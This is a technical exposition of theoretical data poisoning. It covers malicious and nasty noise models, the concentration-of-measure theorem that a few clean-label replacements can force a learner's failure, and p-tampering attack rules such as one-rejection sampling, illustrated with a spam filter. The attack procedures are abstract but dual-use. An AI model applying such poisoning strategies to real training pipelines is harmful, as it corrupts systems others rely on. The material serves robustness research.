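# Concentration of measure and the limits of learning from poisoned training data

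## Training data as a target: definitions and attack models

In a data poisoning attack, an adversary alters some of a machine-learning system's training examples before training starts, but leaves the training procedure and the finished model alone. In an evasion attack, the adversary alters an input to the finished model instead of interfering with training. Poisoning is a concern when training data come from many contributors over a long time, since some of them may be hostile and nobody can check every item.

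Trying attacks on a particular learning algorithm can show how much harm a small number of altered training examples can do to it. From 2017 on, a group around Saeed Mahloujifar and Mohammad Mahmoody at the University of Virginia looked for an answer that would cover a very broad range of learning algorithms. They used a fact of probability theory called concentration of measure: in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that is not extremely improbable. A training set is a point in such a space, and changing a few examples moves that point a short distance. This is enough to reach a training set on which the algorithm fails, provided that such training sets were not vanishingly rare to begin with.

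### A filter that usually works

Take a spam filter. It has to give each message x a label y, spam or not spam. Messages arrive according to some probability distribution D, and a function c, the concept, gives every message its correct label. A *learner* L is an algorithm that takes a list of labelled messages and outputs a *hypothesis* h, which here is simply a trained filter. The *risk* of h is the probability that it mislabels a fresh message:

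Risk(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)], with x drawn from D.

The training set is a sequence of n labelled messages, T = ((x₁, c(x₁)), …, (xₙ, c(xₙ))), with each xᵢ drawn independently from D. T is a vector with n coordinates, each holding one whole labelled message. The set of all such vectors, with the probabilities that D induces, is a *product space*. The *Hamming distance* between two training sets is the number of positions in which they differ, so replacing one message with a different one gives a training set at distance 1, however similar the two messages are.

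Since h depends on the random draw of T, a guarantee for a learner needs two numbers, which come from Leslie Valiant's 1984 model, usually called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A learner meets the (ε, δ) standard if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of T, the hypothesis L(T) has risk at most ε. The number ε is the *error* and 1 − δ is the *confidence*. The original model requires this under every distribution D, a strong requirement that much of the early theory depends on.

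A user may care less about risk than about one particular message. Suppose that message is a genuine invoice, x₀, that n = 10,000, and that 1% of possible training sets, weighted by probability, lead to a filter that marks the invoice as spam. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, call this 1% the *chosen-instance error* of x₀. Risk is instead the probability that a fixed filter misclassifies a random message. The mean chosen-instance error over messages equals the mean risk over training sets, so a learner with a mean risk of 1% has some message whose chosen-instance error is at least 1%.

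A *bad property* is a yes-or-no fact about the trained filter that the adversary wants to be true, such as that it mislabels the invoice or that its risk exceeds ε. If the learner is deterministic, the same training set always yields the same filter, so the training sets that lead to the bad property form a definite region of the product space. The probability of that region is the *initial probability* μ, which is 0.01 for the invoice.

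A poisoning adversary takes T and passes on a training set T′ of the same length. Fixing the length restricts the adversary, so an attack that succeeds under this rule is a stronger result. The adversary's *budget* is b if T and T′ never differ in more than b positions, and η = b/n is the budget as a fraction of the training set. Some theorems bound the average number of changes instead. The *residual probability* γ is the chance that the attack fails. If a learner gets the invoice right 99% of the time, an attack on it with γ = 0.01 makes the learner get it wrong 99% of the time.

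### Malicious and nasty noise

*Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (Valiant, 1985), published one year after Valiant proposed the PAC model, began the study of what later authors call *malicious noise*. Each time the learner asks for an example, it receives an honest one with probability 1 − η. With probability η, an adversary chooses both the example and its label. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the target concept, the distribution and the learner's current internal state.

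In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), Kearns and Li showed that, for almost any class of concepts, a learner can guarantee error ε only if the rate of this noise is below ε/(1 + ε). To guarantee 90% accuracy, for example, a filter needs training data with fewer than one bad example in eleven. Neither more data nor more computation raises this limit.

The proof is short. Let a single message x* carry probability ε, and take two possible concepts that disagree about x* and agree about everything else. Whenever the adversary gets a turn, it sends x* with the wrong label. The learner then receives x* with the right label at rate (1 − η)ε and with the wrong label at rate η. When the two rates are equal, which happens at η = ε/(1 + ε), the data look exactly the same under both concepts. A filter that commits itself to a label for x* has risk at least ε under one of them. (Kearns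 and Li's own construction needs four points, because in their model positive and negative examples come from separate sources.)

Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (1999), in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*, whose journal version followed in 2002, gave the adversary considerably more power. A *nasty* adversary reads the entire sample, then chooses which examples to replace and what to replace them with. The only constraint is that the number of replacements must follow the same binomial distribution as under malicious noise, with mean ηn. The lowest error that any learner can guarantee rises to 2η. The argument again uses a single message that makes up a noticeable share of the mail. Let x* make up 2% of the mail and let η be 1%. Among 10,000 messages there are about 200 copies of x*, and the adversary relabels half of them. The labels on x* are then split about evenly whichever concept is true,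 and a filter that assigns x* either label is wrong on 2% of the mail in one of the two cases. Bshouty and colleagues also proved a matching upper bound when running time is unlimited. For any class of finite VC dimension (the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way), a moderate number of examples brings the error as close to 2η as one likes.

Both proofs assume that the learner commits to a deterministic hypothesis. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) shows that allowing the hypothesis to randomize its predictions lowers the best guaranteed error. Under malicious noise, the error falls from η/(1 − η) to half of that. Under nasty noise, it falls from 2η to 1.5η, or to η if the learner knows the distribution of the unlabelled messages. Blanc also observes that a deterministic hypothesis can do about as well as a randomized one when no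 single message carries much probability.

All of these bounds are proportional to η. An adversary who corrupts 1% of the mail can force a risk of between 0.5% and 2%, depending on the model, and a suitable learner can keep the risk from exceeding that level.

### Four choices that define an attack

Malicious and nasty noise differ in how the training examples to be corrupted are selected and in what the adversary knows when it replaces them. Later work on poisoning added distinctions based on labels and the adversary's aim.

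If the positions are chosen at random, the examples the adversary does not control are still an honest random sample, only a smaller one. An adversary who chooses the positions can also remove information from the sample. A construction from *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2017) can be adapted to the spam filter. Suppose there are 100 equally common kinds of message, and the learner already knows whether each kind is spam, except for kind 100. Kind 100 appears about 100 times in a sample of 10,000 messages. With η = 0.02, the adversary may replace 200 messages, which is almost always enough to swap every message of kind 100 for a correctly labelled one of kind 99. The learner must then guess whether kind 100, about 1% of the mail, is spam. A larger sample would not help, because the number of messages the adversary may replace grows in proportion.

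Attack models also differ in what the adversary knows. An *online* adversary decides on each example knowing only the earlier ones and, in some models, the current one. An *offline* adversary reads the whole training set first. Seeing the current example can matter. The construction just described is a *strong budget attack*, because the adversary has to recognise a message of kind 100 before using any budget on it. In a *weak budget attack*, the adversary must commit to a position before the example there arrives, so the untouched examples are again an honest sample and learning is still possible. When the positions are chosen at random, seeing the current example gives no advantage, because an adversary who can sample from D can draw a substitute for it.

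These distinctions matter most for learners with limited computing time. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two classical models for polynomial-time algorithms. When the learner must work for every distribution, the models are essentially equivalent. An efficient learner for malicious noise at rate η can be converted into one for nasty noise at the same rate, though its error rises from ε to roughly ε(1 − η) + η. When the distribution is fixed in advance, the noise rates that efficient learners tolerate can differ by an arbitrarily large factor, assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, a standard assumption in cryptography). In the construction that shows this, the labels of certain examples encode a secret key. A malicious adversary can place a contradictory example beside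 an honest one, but the learner can use the contradiction to identify which part of the key is damaged. A nasty adversary can also remove the honest example, which leaves the learner no way to detect the damage.

The classical adversaries may use false labels, but a *clean-label* adversary must ensure that every pair (x, y) in T′ satisfies y = c(x). It can still repeat one uninformative message a thousand times, or choose genuine messages that happen to mislead this particular learner. Mahloujifar and colleagues call such attacks plausible or defensible, and point out that the adversary can always claim that its examples came from the honest source. Checking the labels by hand would find no errors. The restriction does weaken the adversary, because clean-label tampering at random positions cannot make the labels independent of the messages and the data therefore worthless, as an adversary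 can when it controls half the examples and chooses their labels freely.

Finally, attacks differ in their aim. An *indiscriminate* attack tries to raise the risk (the error on a random message), and the classical bounds concern this case. A *targeted* adversary knows the invoice x₀ before touching the data and wants the filter to fail on it. Because a single invoice has almost no probability, a filter can keep its risk below 2η and still get x₀ wrong after nearly every poisoned training run. A theorem on near-certain failure at one point therefore does not contradict the reassuring bounds of the previous section.

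| Model | Who picks the positions | What the adversary knows | Labels | Usual aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | Chance, with probability η each | Earlier examples | Any | Risk |
| Strong malicious noise | Chance, with probability η each | Whole training set | Any | Risk |
| Nasty noise | Adversary, ηn on average | Whole training set | Any | Risk |
| p-tampering | Chance, with probability p each | Earlier and current examples | Correct only | One test point, or risk |
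| Weak budget attack | Adversary, at most b | Earlier examples | Correct only | Risk |
| Strong budget attack | Adversary, at most b | Earlier and current examples | Correct only | Risk |
| Offline clean-label attack | Adversary, at most b | Whole training set | Correct only | Any bad property |

### Amplifying a failure that already happens

The impossibility proofs for malicious and nasty noise use wrong labels and a specially constructed distribution, in which two concepts disagree about one message that has substantial probability. This is legitimate against a PAC learner in Valiant's sense, which must succeed under every distribution, so a single distribution on which it fails is enough. The proofs are less informative for someone filtering real mail, where perhaps no message makes up close to 2% of the traffic.

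Mahloujifar and colleagues showed in 2018 that, for any distribution D, any concept and any deterministic learner, an offline clean-label adversary can make a bad property hold almost always by replacing on the order of √n examples, up to a logarithmic factor. The weaker p-tampering adversary raises the property's probability by an amount roughly proportional to p.

These attacks can only cause failures that honest data would sometimes cause anyway. The adversary looks for a training set close to the one at hand on which the learner fails on its own. If no correctly labelled training set makes the filter reject the invoice, no clean-label attack can succeed, whatever its budget. A low average risk does not show whether a given message is vulnerable. A learner with a risk of 1% might fail on the same 1% of messages after every training run and never on the rest, so the attack would have no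 chance of failure to amplify on those other messages. In most cases, though, the errors probably vary with the training sample. A PAC guarantee also offers little protection, because the usual proofs only bound the probability of failure by one over some power of n, and the 2018 attack can start from a probability that small.

The restriction to deterministic learners has a similar explanation. Suppose a randomized learner rejects the invoice with probability exactly 1% on every possible training set. Its chosen-instance error is 1%, as before, but the adversary cannot raise it by changing the data because all training sets are equally bad. With a deterministic learner, the 1% comes entirely from the choice of data, which the adversary controls. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that their attack still works against randomized learners if one defines the bad property on the training set itself,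 for instance as "the learner rejects the invoice more often than not when trained on this set". The initial probability μ is then the chance of drawing such a set from honest data.

In the p-tampering paper, Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that a learner must do much better on honest data than would otherwise be necessary if it is to withstand poisoning. A 1% chance of losing one invoice may be acceptable when the training data are drawn at random, but an adversary can exploit that chance to make the loss more likely.

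## Why a few changed examples are enough: concentration in product spaces

Two training sets of 10,000 messages drawn independently usually differ in almost every position, so the Hamming distance between them is close to 10,000. The training sets on which the spam filter rejects the invoice form a region with a total probability of 1%. At least 99% of training sets, weighted by probability, lie within 303 changes of this region. This holds for any region with that probability, whatever deterministic learner produced it. One might guess that a typical training set would need thousands of changes, because random training sets lie so far apart. Talagrand (1994), in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*, blames such wrong guesses on our geometric intuition, which works in up to three dimensions and fails in spaces with many.

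### The poisoning theorem

Call the set of correctly labelled training sets that lead to the bad property the *bad region*, B. Its probability is μ. In their 2018 paper, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2019, Mahloujifar and colleagues proved two statements about any deterministic learner:

- For any γ between 0 and 1, an offline clean-label adversary who changes at most √(n · ln(1/(μγ))) examples can make the bad property hold with probability at least 1 − γ.
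- An offline clean-label adversary can make the bad property certain by changing, on average, at most √(n · ln(1/μ)/2) examples.

The paper states the result twice, for two choices of bad property. One choice is that the filter errs on a fixed message such as the invoice. Then μ is the chosen-instance error, and the attack raises it to 1 − γ, or to 1 if only the average number of changes matters. (For this case the paper gives the average as √(n · ln(1/μ)), without the division by 2, but the same proof yields the smaller figure.)

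The other choice is that the filter's risk exceeds some threshold ε. If the learner's confidence at that threshold is 1 − δ, then μ = δ, and the attack lowers the confidence to γ, or to 0 in the average version. The attack only has to push the risk past ε, so the risk may end up barely above it. The adversary can aim at a higher threshold, but honest data produce very bad filters less often than slightly bad ones, so μ is smaller and the attack needs more changes. The theorem is therefore consistent with the upper bound for nasty noise, where a suitable learner keeps its risk close to 2η. For both results to hold, the probability that such a learner exceeds that risk on honest data must be exponentially small in n.

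### Distance to the bad region

For a training set T, let f(T) be the Hamming distance from T to the nearest member of B. This is the minimum number of examples an adversary must replace to turn T into a training set on which the learner fails, so f(T) is zero when T is in B.

Replacing one example changes f by at most 1. Suppose T and T* differ in a single position. One route from T* to B changes that position to match T and then follows the shortest route from T to B, so f(T*) ≤ f(T) + 1. Swapping T and T* in this argument gives f(T) ≤ f(T*) + 1.

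An inequality that Colin McDiarmid published in 1989 covers every function of n independent inputs with this property. Write m for the mean of f over honest training sets. Then, for every t ≥ 0,

Pr[f ≤ m − t] ≤ exp(−2t²/n)  and  Pr[f ≥ m + t] ≤ exp(−2t²/n).

So f is rarely more than a few multiples of √n from its mean m. This alone does not help the adversary, because m might be large. If m were n/2, nearly every training set would be about n/2 changes from the bad region.

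The lower tail rules this out. A training set lies in B exactly when f = 0, which means that f falls short of its mean by the full amount m. Setting t = m gives

μ = Pr[f ≤ 0] ≤ exp(−2m²/n),  and hence  m ≤ √(n · ln(1/μ)/2).

If the average distance were many times √n, training sets at distance zero would be far rarer than they are. In the invoice example, μ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, so the average distance is at most 152.

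The upper tail then limits how many training sets lie much farther away than average. The bound exp(−2t²/n) equals γ when t = √(n · ln(1/γ)/2). So, with probability at least 1 − γ, the distance from T to the bad region is less than

√(n · ln(1/μ)/2) + √(n · ln(1/γ)/2).

To get the budget in the theorem, use the fact that √a + √c ≤ √(2(a + c)) for any non-negative a and c. (Square both sides. What remains is 2√(ac) ≤ a + c, which holds because (√a − √c)² is never negative.) Putting the two terms above in place of √a and √c gives

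√(n · ln(1/μ) + n · ln(1/γ)) = √(n · ln(1/(μγ))).

The two-term sum equals the single square root when μ = γ. Otherwise, the sum is smaller, and an adversary can make fewer changes by using it.

*Random noise increases Kolmogorov complexity and Hausdorff dimension* (Posobin and Shen, 2018) gives this derivation in a symmetric form. If two sets in a product space have probabilities μ and γ, the distance between them is at most the two-term sum. Here one set is the bad region, and the other consists of the training sets that the adversary cannot move into it within the budget. The second set must have probability less than γ, because otherwise the bound would put it closer to the bad region than it is.

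### Why McDiarmid's inequality holds

The proof tracks the expected distance as the examples arrive one by one. Let Uᵢ be the expected value of f given the first i examples, averaging over honest draws of the rest. Then U₀ = m before any example arrives and Uₙ = f(T) after the last one, so f(T) − m is the sum of the n steps Uᵢ − Uᵢ₋₁.

Each step has mean zero given the earlier examples, since Uᵢ₋₁ is by definition the average of Uᵢ over the possible values of example i. Each step also stays within an interval of length 1. Changing example i doesn't affect the distribution of the later examples, because the draws are independent, and it changes f by at most 1 for any fixed values of those examples. It therefore changes Uᵢ, the average of f over the later examples, by at most 1.

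Wassily Hoeffding showed in 1963 that a random quantity U with mean zero, taking values in an interval of length 1, satisfies E[exp(sU)] ≤ exp(s²/8) for every s. Because the exponential function is convex, E[exp(sU)] is largest when U takes only the two end values of the interval. If p is the probability of the upper value, the logarithm of E[exp(sU)] is then ln(1 − p + pe^s) − ps. This expression and its slope are both zero at s = 0, and its second derivative never exceeds 1/4, so integrating twice shows that the logarithm is at most s²/8.

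Applying this bound to the n steps in turn, starting from the last, gives E[exp(s(f − m))] ≤ exp(ns²/8). For s ≥ 0, Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds k times its mean with probability at most 1/k) then gives

Pr[f ≥ m + t] ≤ exp(−st + ns²/8).

The right-hand side is smallest at s = 4t/n, where it equals exp(−2t²/n). The same argument applied to −f bounds the lower tail.

The distance typically moves by only about √n because upward and downward steps mostly cancel, as heads and tails do in a long run of coin tosses. They cancel because each step has mean zero whatever came before. If all n steps went in the same direction, the distance could move by as much as n.

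### The attack

Almost every training set is close to a bad one, so the adversary can attack by substituting the bad one. Given T, the adversary computes f(T). If f(T) is at most b, it picks a member of B within b changes of T and gives it to the learner as T′. If f(T) is larger than b, it leaves T alone. The attack fails only in the second case, which has probability at most γ when b = √(n · ln(1/(μγ))).

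In the average version, the adversary has no limit on the number of changes and always moves to the nearest member of B. The bad property then holds every time, and the adversary makes m changes on average. This version does not use the upper tail.

The attack is clean-label because B contains only correctly labelled training sets. The theorem is correct, but the last lines of the printed proof confuse the confidence with its complement and the successful case with the unsuccessful one.

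The messages that the adversary inserts depend entirely on the learner, and the theorem does not describe them. Some learners fail after far fewer than √n changes. For example, a filter that copies the label of the most similar training message will reject the invoice after a single replacement if some genuine spam message resembles the invoice more closely than any legitimate message does. The budget in the theorem is enough even for the bad region that is hardest to reach.

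### How the budget depends on n and μ

With μ = γ = 0.01, the budget is √(n · ln 10,000), or about 3.03√n. For 10,000 examples this is about 303 changes, or 3% of the data. For 1,000,000 examples it is about 3,035 changes, or 0.3%.

The budget depends on the initial probability only through the square root of a logarithm, so it rises slowly as failures become rarer. The table keeps γ at 0.01, and its last column gives the average number of changes that makes the failure certain.

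| Initial probability μ | Budget, n = 10,000 | Budget, n = 1,000,000 | Average for certainty, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 303 (3.0%) | 3,035 (0.30%) | 152 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 372 (3.7%) | 3,717 (0.37%) | 215 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 480 (4.8%) | 4,799 (0.48%) | 303 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 712 (7.1%) | 7,117 (0.71%) | 480 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1,533 (15.3%) | 15,325 (1.5%) | 1,073 |

Making the failure a million times rarer, from one in a hundred to one in a hundred million, raises the budget the adversary needs by less than 60%. An adversary who controls 7% of the smaller training set can cause even a failure that has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ on honest data.

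The effect of collecting more data depends on what happens to μ. If μ stays at 1%, the share that the adversary needs falls as 1/√n, and a larger training set is easier to poison in relative terms. More realistically, failures become rarer as the data grow. But if μ falls only as a power of n, say as 1/n², the budget is still of order √(n · ln n), and the share still shrinks towards zero. The adversary needs a fixed share only if μ falls exponentially. When μ = e^(−αn) for some constant α, the budget is close to √α · n for large n, which is linear in n. With α = 0.01, for example, it approaches 10% of the training set. (The two-term sum gives about 7%.)

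The theorem also implies how reliable a learner must be on honest data to resist poisoning. Suppose a filter gets the invoice right more than half the time, whichever 500 of its 10,000 training messages a clean-label adversary replaces. Then its chance of getting the invoice wrong after training on honest data must be below 2e⁻²⁵, which is about 3 in 100 billion. Nobody could confirm such a small figure by retraining the filter and counting the failures, so it would have to come from a proof about the learner.

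### Why √n is the right order

A simple learner shows that the number of changes a general attack needs cannot be reduced to a smaller power of n. Suppose that half of all mail carries an attachment, and that the learner rejects the invoice exactly when more than n/2 + 1.163√n of its n training messages have attachments. For n = 10,000, this means more than 5,116 messages. The number of messages with attachments in an honest sample has mean 5,000 and standard deviation 50, so it exceeds the threshold about 1% of the time.

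Each replacement raises the count by at most one. About 1% of honest samples contain fewer than 4,884 attachments, and a sample with exactly 4,884 needs 233 replacements to pass the threshold. An adversary therefore needs a budget of about 233, or 2.33√n, to succeed 99% of the time, compared with the theorem's 303. False labels would not reduce this number, because the learner uses only the attachments. The learner is contrived, but the theorem covers every deterministic learner, so one example is enough to establish the order of growth. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, describe the bound √(n · ln(1/(μγ))) as optimal up to a constant factor. They use the same kind of example, a set of bit strings with few ones, to show that typical points can be at a distance of order √n from the set.

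For data of this kind, with one fair bit per example, 2.33 is essentially the exact constant because of a theorem that Lawrence Harper proved in 1966. The theorem concerns a set A of n-bit strings that is enlarged by adding every string within t changes of A. *Uniqueness in Harper's vertex-isoperimetric theorem* (Räty, 2018) states that, for a given size of A, the enlarged set is smallest when A is an initial segment of a particular ordering of the strings. Such a segment is a Hamming ball (all strings within some distance of a fixed string), possibly with part of the next layer added. The rule about attachments defines a ball of this kind, centred on the string in which every message has an attachment, so no other bad region of the same size is harder to reach.

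*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) studies changes to the bits of a test input, but the same mathematics applies to poisoning. For strings of n = 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 bits, direct calculation shows that raising the probability of failure from 1% to 99% takes about 2.34√n changes. The paper's proven bound for all n is 3.04√n, with almost the same constant as the poisoning theorem. Making failure certain takes about 1.17√n changes on average, compared with the 1.52√n given by McDiarmid's inequality.

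The gap between 2.33 and 3.03 comes from the tail bound exp(−2t²/n), which overstates how often a sum of fair coin tosses strays far from its mean. This overstatement has a smaller relative effect on the bound for rarer events. For example, a learner might reject the invoice only when at least 60% of its 10,000 training messages have attachments, which happens in about one in 10⁸⁹ honest samples. An attacker would need to add attachments to 1,000 messages in a typical sample, and the theorem's average bound is 1,013. The example also shows that linear growth in the number of changes is unavoidable for exponentially rare failures, because an attack on this learner has to add attachments to about 10% of the messages, whatever the value of n.

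In 1994, Talagrand asked whether other kinds of data could be worse for the adversary than fair coin tosses. Specifically, he asked whether every region with probability at least 1/2 in any product space expands at the rate exp(−2k²/n), up to a constant factor, where k is the number of changes. He noted that standard arguments reduce the problem to examples with two possible values, and he thought fair coin tosses were intuitively the worst case.

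The adversary needs fewer changes when attributes are uneven. If only 1% of mail has an attachment, the count in 10,000 messages has a standard deviation of about 10 instead of 50. Raising the adversary's chance of success from 1% to 99% then takes about 46 changes. Talagrand also proved bounds for two-valued data in which n is in effect multiplied by 4p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of the values. Up to a correction term, the reduction applies to every region, not just those defined by counting attachments.

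### Where the mathematics comes from

The geometric fact is much older than its use against learning algorithms. In 1980 Dan Amir and Vitali Milman proved results that imply it, as did Milman and Gideon Schechtman in 1986. Talagrand credits Milman and Schechtman with the bound for Hamming distance, which they proved in special cases by an argument that works unchanged in general. They used martingales (sequences like U₀, …, Uₙ above, whose steps have mean zero given the past), a method Talagrand traces to Bernard Maurey. McDiarmid's 1989 version has the constant 2 in the exponent.

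Talagrand's own proof uses induction on the number of coordinates. He bounds the average of exp(s · f) by exp(s²n/4)/μ, adding one coordinate at a time, and reaches

Pr[f ≥ k] ≤ exp(−k²/n)/μ.

Setting the right-hand side equal to γ and solving for k gives k = √(n · ln(1/(μγ))), which is the budget in the poisoning theorem. Mahloujifar and colleagues used this inequality from Talagrand for the first statement of their theorem and McDiarmid's for the second. Talagrand sharpened his inequality to get the two-term sum, and remarked that the result matched the best bound obtained with martingales.

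Information theorists reached a version of the same fact separately. In 1976 Rudolf Ahlswede, Péter Gács and János Körner proved that if a set in a product space is not too improbable, adding every point that can be reached from it by changing a small fraction of the n coordinates gives a set with probability close to 1. They called this the *blowing-up lemma*. According to *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012), it was the first explicit use of concentration of measure in the field. The original proof was technical and relied on an inequality of Grigory Margulis about the boundaries of sets. Katalin Marton found a simpler proof in 1986.

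Their use of the lemma resembles the poisoning attack, but it makes success likely instead of failure. Suppose a code for a noisy channel works only for a small fraction of error patterns. By the lemma, almost every error pattern is a few changes away from one the decoder can correct, so a short hint about where to make those changes lets the decoder succeed almost always. But a short hint cannot carry much information. If the code transmits too fast even for a decoder with the hint, its chance of working without the hint must have been tiny. *A strong converse for stabilizer codes over Pauli channels* (Tomamichel, 2026) extends this argument to a class of quantum codes and derives the lemma from McDiarmid's two tails in the same way as above.

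### What the theorem assumes

The examples must be independent, though they need not come from the same distribution. Without independence, the conclusion can fail completely. Suppose a company trains its filter on the archive of one randomly chosen office, the French one with probability 1% and the German one otherwise. Suppose also that the filter rejects the invoice only when its training data are French. The initial probability of rejection is 1%, as before. But every French archive differs from every German archive in all n positions, so an adversary who can change 303 examples cannot raise that probability.

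Milder dependence can increase the number of messages an adversary must change without removing the threat. If 10,000 messages form 1,000 independent threads of ten messages each, each thread can be treated as a single coordinate. The theorem then gives a budget of about 96 threads, which may mean replacing up to 960 messages, roughly three times as many as with independent messages. Etesami and colleagues also prove a version for sequences in which each item depends on the earlier ones, but there the source draws later items in response to the adversary's changes, an advantage that someone editing a finished archive does not have.

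The learner must be deterministic, for the reason given earlier, or the adversary must know its random choices in advance.

The initial probability of failure, μ, must not be negligible. If μ is zero, there is no failure to amplify. If μ is exponentially small in n, the adversary must change a fixed share of the data, as with the rule that requires attachments in 60% of messages. If μ is below e⁻ⁿ, the budget exceeds n and the theorem is trivially true.

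The adversary must see the whole training set before making any change, because the nearest member of B depends on all n examples. Two training sets with the same first 5,000 messages may need different replacements among those 5,000, so an online adversary cannot carry out this attack.

Finally, the adversary has unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the learner, the distribution and the correct labels. The proof shows that a bad training set exists nearby, but gives no practical way to find it. There are about 10⁵⁸⁸ ways to choose 303 positions out of 10,000, not counting the choice of replacements, and checking each candidate requires retraining the filter. Etesami and colleagues later gave an attack that runs in polynomial time when μ and γ are not too small, with a budget of the same order.

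## Tampering at random positions: p-tampering attacks

A p-tampering adversary modifies training examples as they arrive, following an explicit rule that runs in polynomial time. But the examples it controls are selected at random, and it can guarantee only a much smaller effect than an adversary that has the finished training set and unlimited computing power.

In the spam filter example with n = 10,000 and p = 0.1, an independent toss of a biased coin before each message arrives decides whether the adversary has a turn. The adversary therefore inserts about 1,000 correctly labelled messages at random positions, and it cannot save a turn for a more useful moment.

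The p-tampering model is Valiant's malicious noise model, except that the adversary cannot use false labels and sees the earlier training examples instead of the learner's internal state. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, who introduced the model for training data in 2017, pointed out that their attacks work with either kind of knowledge, because the adversary only needs to be able to continue training from its current point.

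### From imperfect random bits to training examples

The model comes from the study of imperfect randomness. In the 1980s Miklos Santha and Umesh Vazirani considered sources of random bits that are slightly biased in unpredictable ways. Whatever the earlier bits were, the next bit is 1 with a probability between (1 − δ)/2 and (1 + δ)/2. They proved that no deterministic function of a long string of these bits gives a single nearly fair bit for every such source. For any function, some source biases the output by an amount of order δ.

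Austrin, Chung and colleagues (2014), in *On the Impossibility of Cryptography with Tamperable Randomness*, turned this result into an attack. They imagined a virus on a computer that generates random bits for cryptography, where the virus controls each bit independently with probability p. If the virus sets every bit it controls to 1, each bit is 1 with probability (1 + p)/2, so the tampered bits form a Santha–Vazirani source with δ = p. Conversely, a virus with unlimited computing power can produce any such source. Austrin and colleagues showed that an efficient virus can bias any efficiently computable function whose output varies, and used this to break every public-key encryption scheme with an advantage proportional to p.

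For a yes-or-no function, the virus can use a greedy strategy. At each bit it controls, it estimates how likely a "yes" is after a 0 and after a 1, and writes whichever makes "yes" more likely. If the function is balanced, this raises the probability of "yes" from 1/2 to about 1/2 + p/2.

A greedy virus can fail when the function takes values between 0 and 1. Suppose that a first bit of 0 fixes the output at 0.51, while a first bit of 1 leaves the output at 0 or 1, with mean 0.49, depending on the later bits. A greedy virus writes 0, after which tampering has no effect. Writing 1 would have let it use the later bits to push the mean above 0.51, unless p is very small. Austrin and colleagues therefore used a milder rule. The virus draws the current bit and all later ones at random, computes the function once, and keeps the current bit with a probability that grows with the result, otherwise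 flipping it.

An email, unlike a bit, has no opposite to flip to. One could encode each email as s bits and attack those, but controlling a whole email with probability p has only as much effect as controlling each bit with probability about p/s, so the gain would be inversely proportional to the email's length. The encoding also requires uniformly random bits, and the bits of an email are not uniformly random. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody therefore designed an attack on whole blocks, where a block can be any item the source draws in one piece, such as a labelled message. Blocks are harder to attack than bits. For some balanced yes-or-no functions of blocks, even an adversary with unlimited computing power cannot raise the probability of "yes" beyond 1/2 + 0.35p.

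### Partial averages and one-rejection sampling

Let f(T) now stand for the outcome of training instead of a distance. It equals 1 if the filter trained on T rejects the invoice, and 0 otherwise. The mean of f over honest training sets is the initial probability μ. The attacks also apply to functions with values between 0 and 1, such as the size of a prediction error.

The *partial average* after i messages is the expected value of f given those messages, if all the remaining ones are honest draws. In the invoice example, it is the probability that the filter will reject the invoice. The partial average starts at μ and ends at f(T). The proof of McDiarmid's inequality uses the same construction to track the distance to the bad region.

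We write u for the partial average before a message arrives, and v(z) for its value if the next message is z. The mean of v(z) over honest draws of z is u, so honest messages don't change the partial average in expectation, and the adversary's gain has to come from its own turns.

In *one-rejection sampling*, the attack that Mahloujifar and Mahmoody proposed, the adversary does the following on each turn:

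1. Draw a candidate message z from D, and draw honest messages for all the later positions as well.
2. Train the learner on the resulting full training set.
3. If the filter rejects the invoice, insert z. If not, discard z and insert a fresh draw from D without testing it.

(If f takes values between 0 and 1, the adversary keeps z with probability f.) A candidate z passes the test with probability v(z), and the average candidate passes with probability u. The adversary inserts z if z is the first candidate and passes, or if the first candidate fails, which has probability 1 − u, and the fresh draw is z. So z is 1 + v(z) − u times as likely as under honest sampling.

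For example, let u be 0.10, and suppose that half of all messages would raise the partial average to 0.12 and the other half would lower it to 0.08. The adversary inserts a message from the first half 51% of the time instead of 50%, so the mean partial average after its turn is 0.1004. In general, the expected gain on a turn is the variance of v(z), here 0.0004. A greedy adversary would gain 0.02, but it would have to know which messages raise the average, and a single training run provides only weak evidence of that.

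On honest data, these small variances add up over all n positions to the variance of f, because the steps of the partial average are uncorrelated. The total gain would therefore be p · Var(f) if the messages before each position were honest, but the adversary's choices change those messages and might lead to training sets where little variance remains. For a yes-or-no property, this loss is limited because the partial average must still end at 0 or 1, and Mahloujifar and Mahmoody proved a gain of at least p/(1 + p) times the variance. For other functions they needed a complicated induction, and the guaranteed gain, after a correction, was p/(3 + 5p) times the variance.

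One-rejection sampling requires only one training run per turn, or about 1,000 runs in the example with 10,000 messages. The adversary does not need to know p, and the guarantee holds even if the probability of control varies from message to message, as long as it never falls below p.

### A rule with an exactly calculable effect

Mahloujifar and colleagues presented a better rule at the Algorithmic Learning Theory conference in 2018. It uses the partial averages directly, and for the moment one can assume that the adversary knows them exactly. On its turn, the adversary draws a candidate z and rejects it with probability

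r(z) = (1 − v(z)) / (1 + (1 − p)(1 − u)).

If the adversary rejects z, it draws another candidate and applies the same test, repeating until it accepts one. Messages that make the bad property less likely have a smaller v(z), so it rejects them more often.

The unusual denominator makes the overall effect easy to calculate. Dividing the acceptance probability 1 − r(z) by its average over honest draws shows that, on the adversary's turns, z is

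(v(z) + (1 − p)(1 − u)) / (1 − p(1 − u))

times as likely as under honest sampling. The adversary has a turn with probability p, and otherwise the source is honest. Combining the two cases gives an overall factor of

(1 − p + p·v(z)) / (1 − p + p·u).

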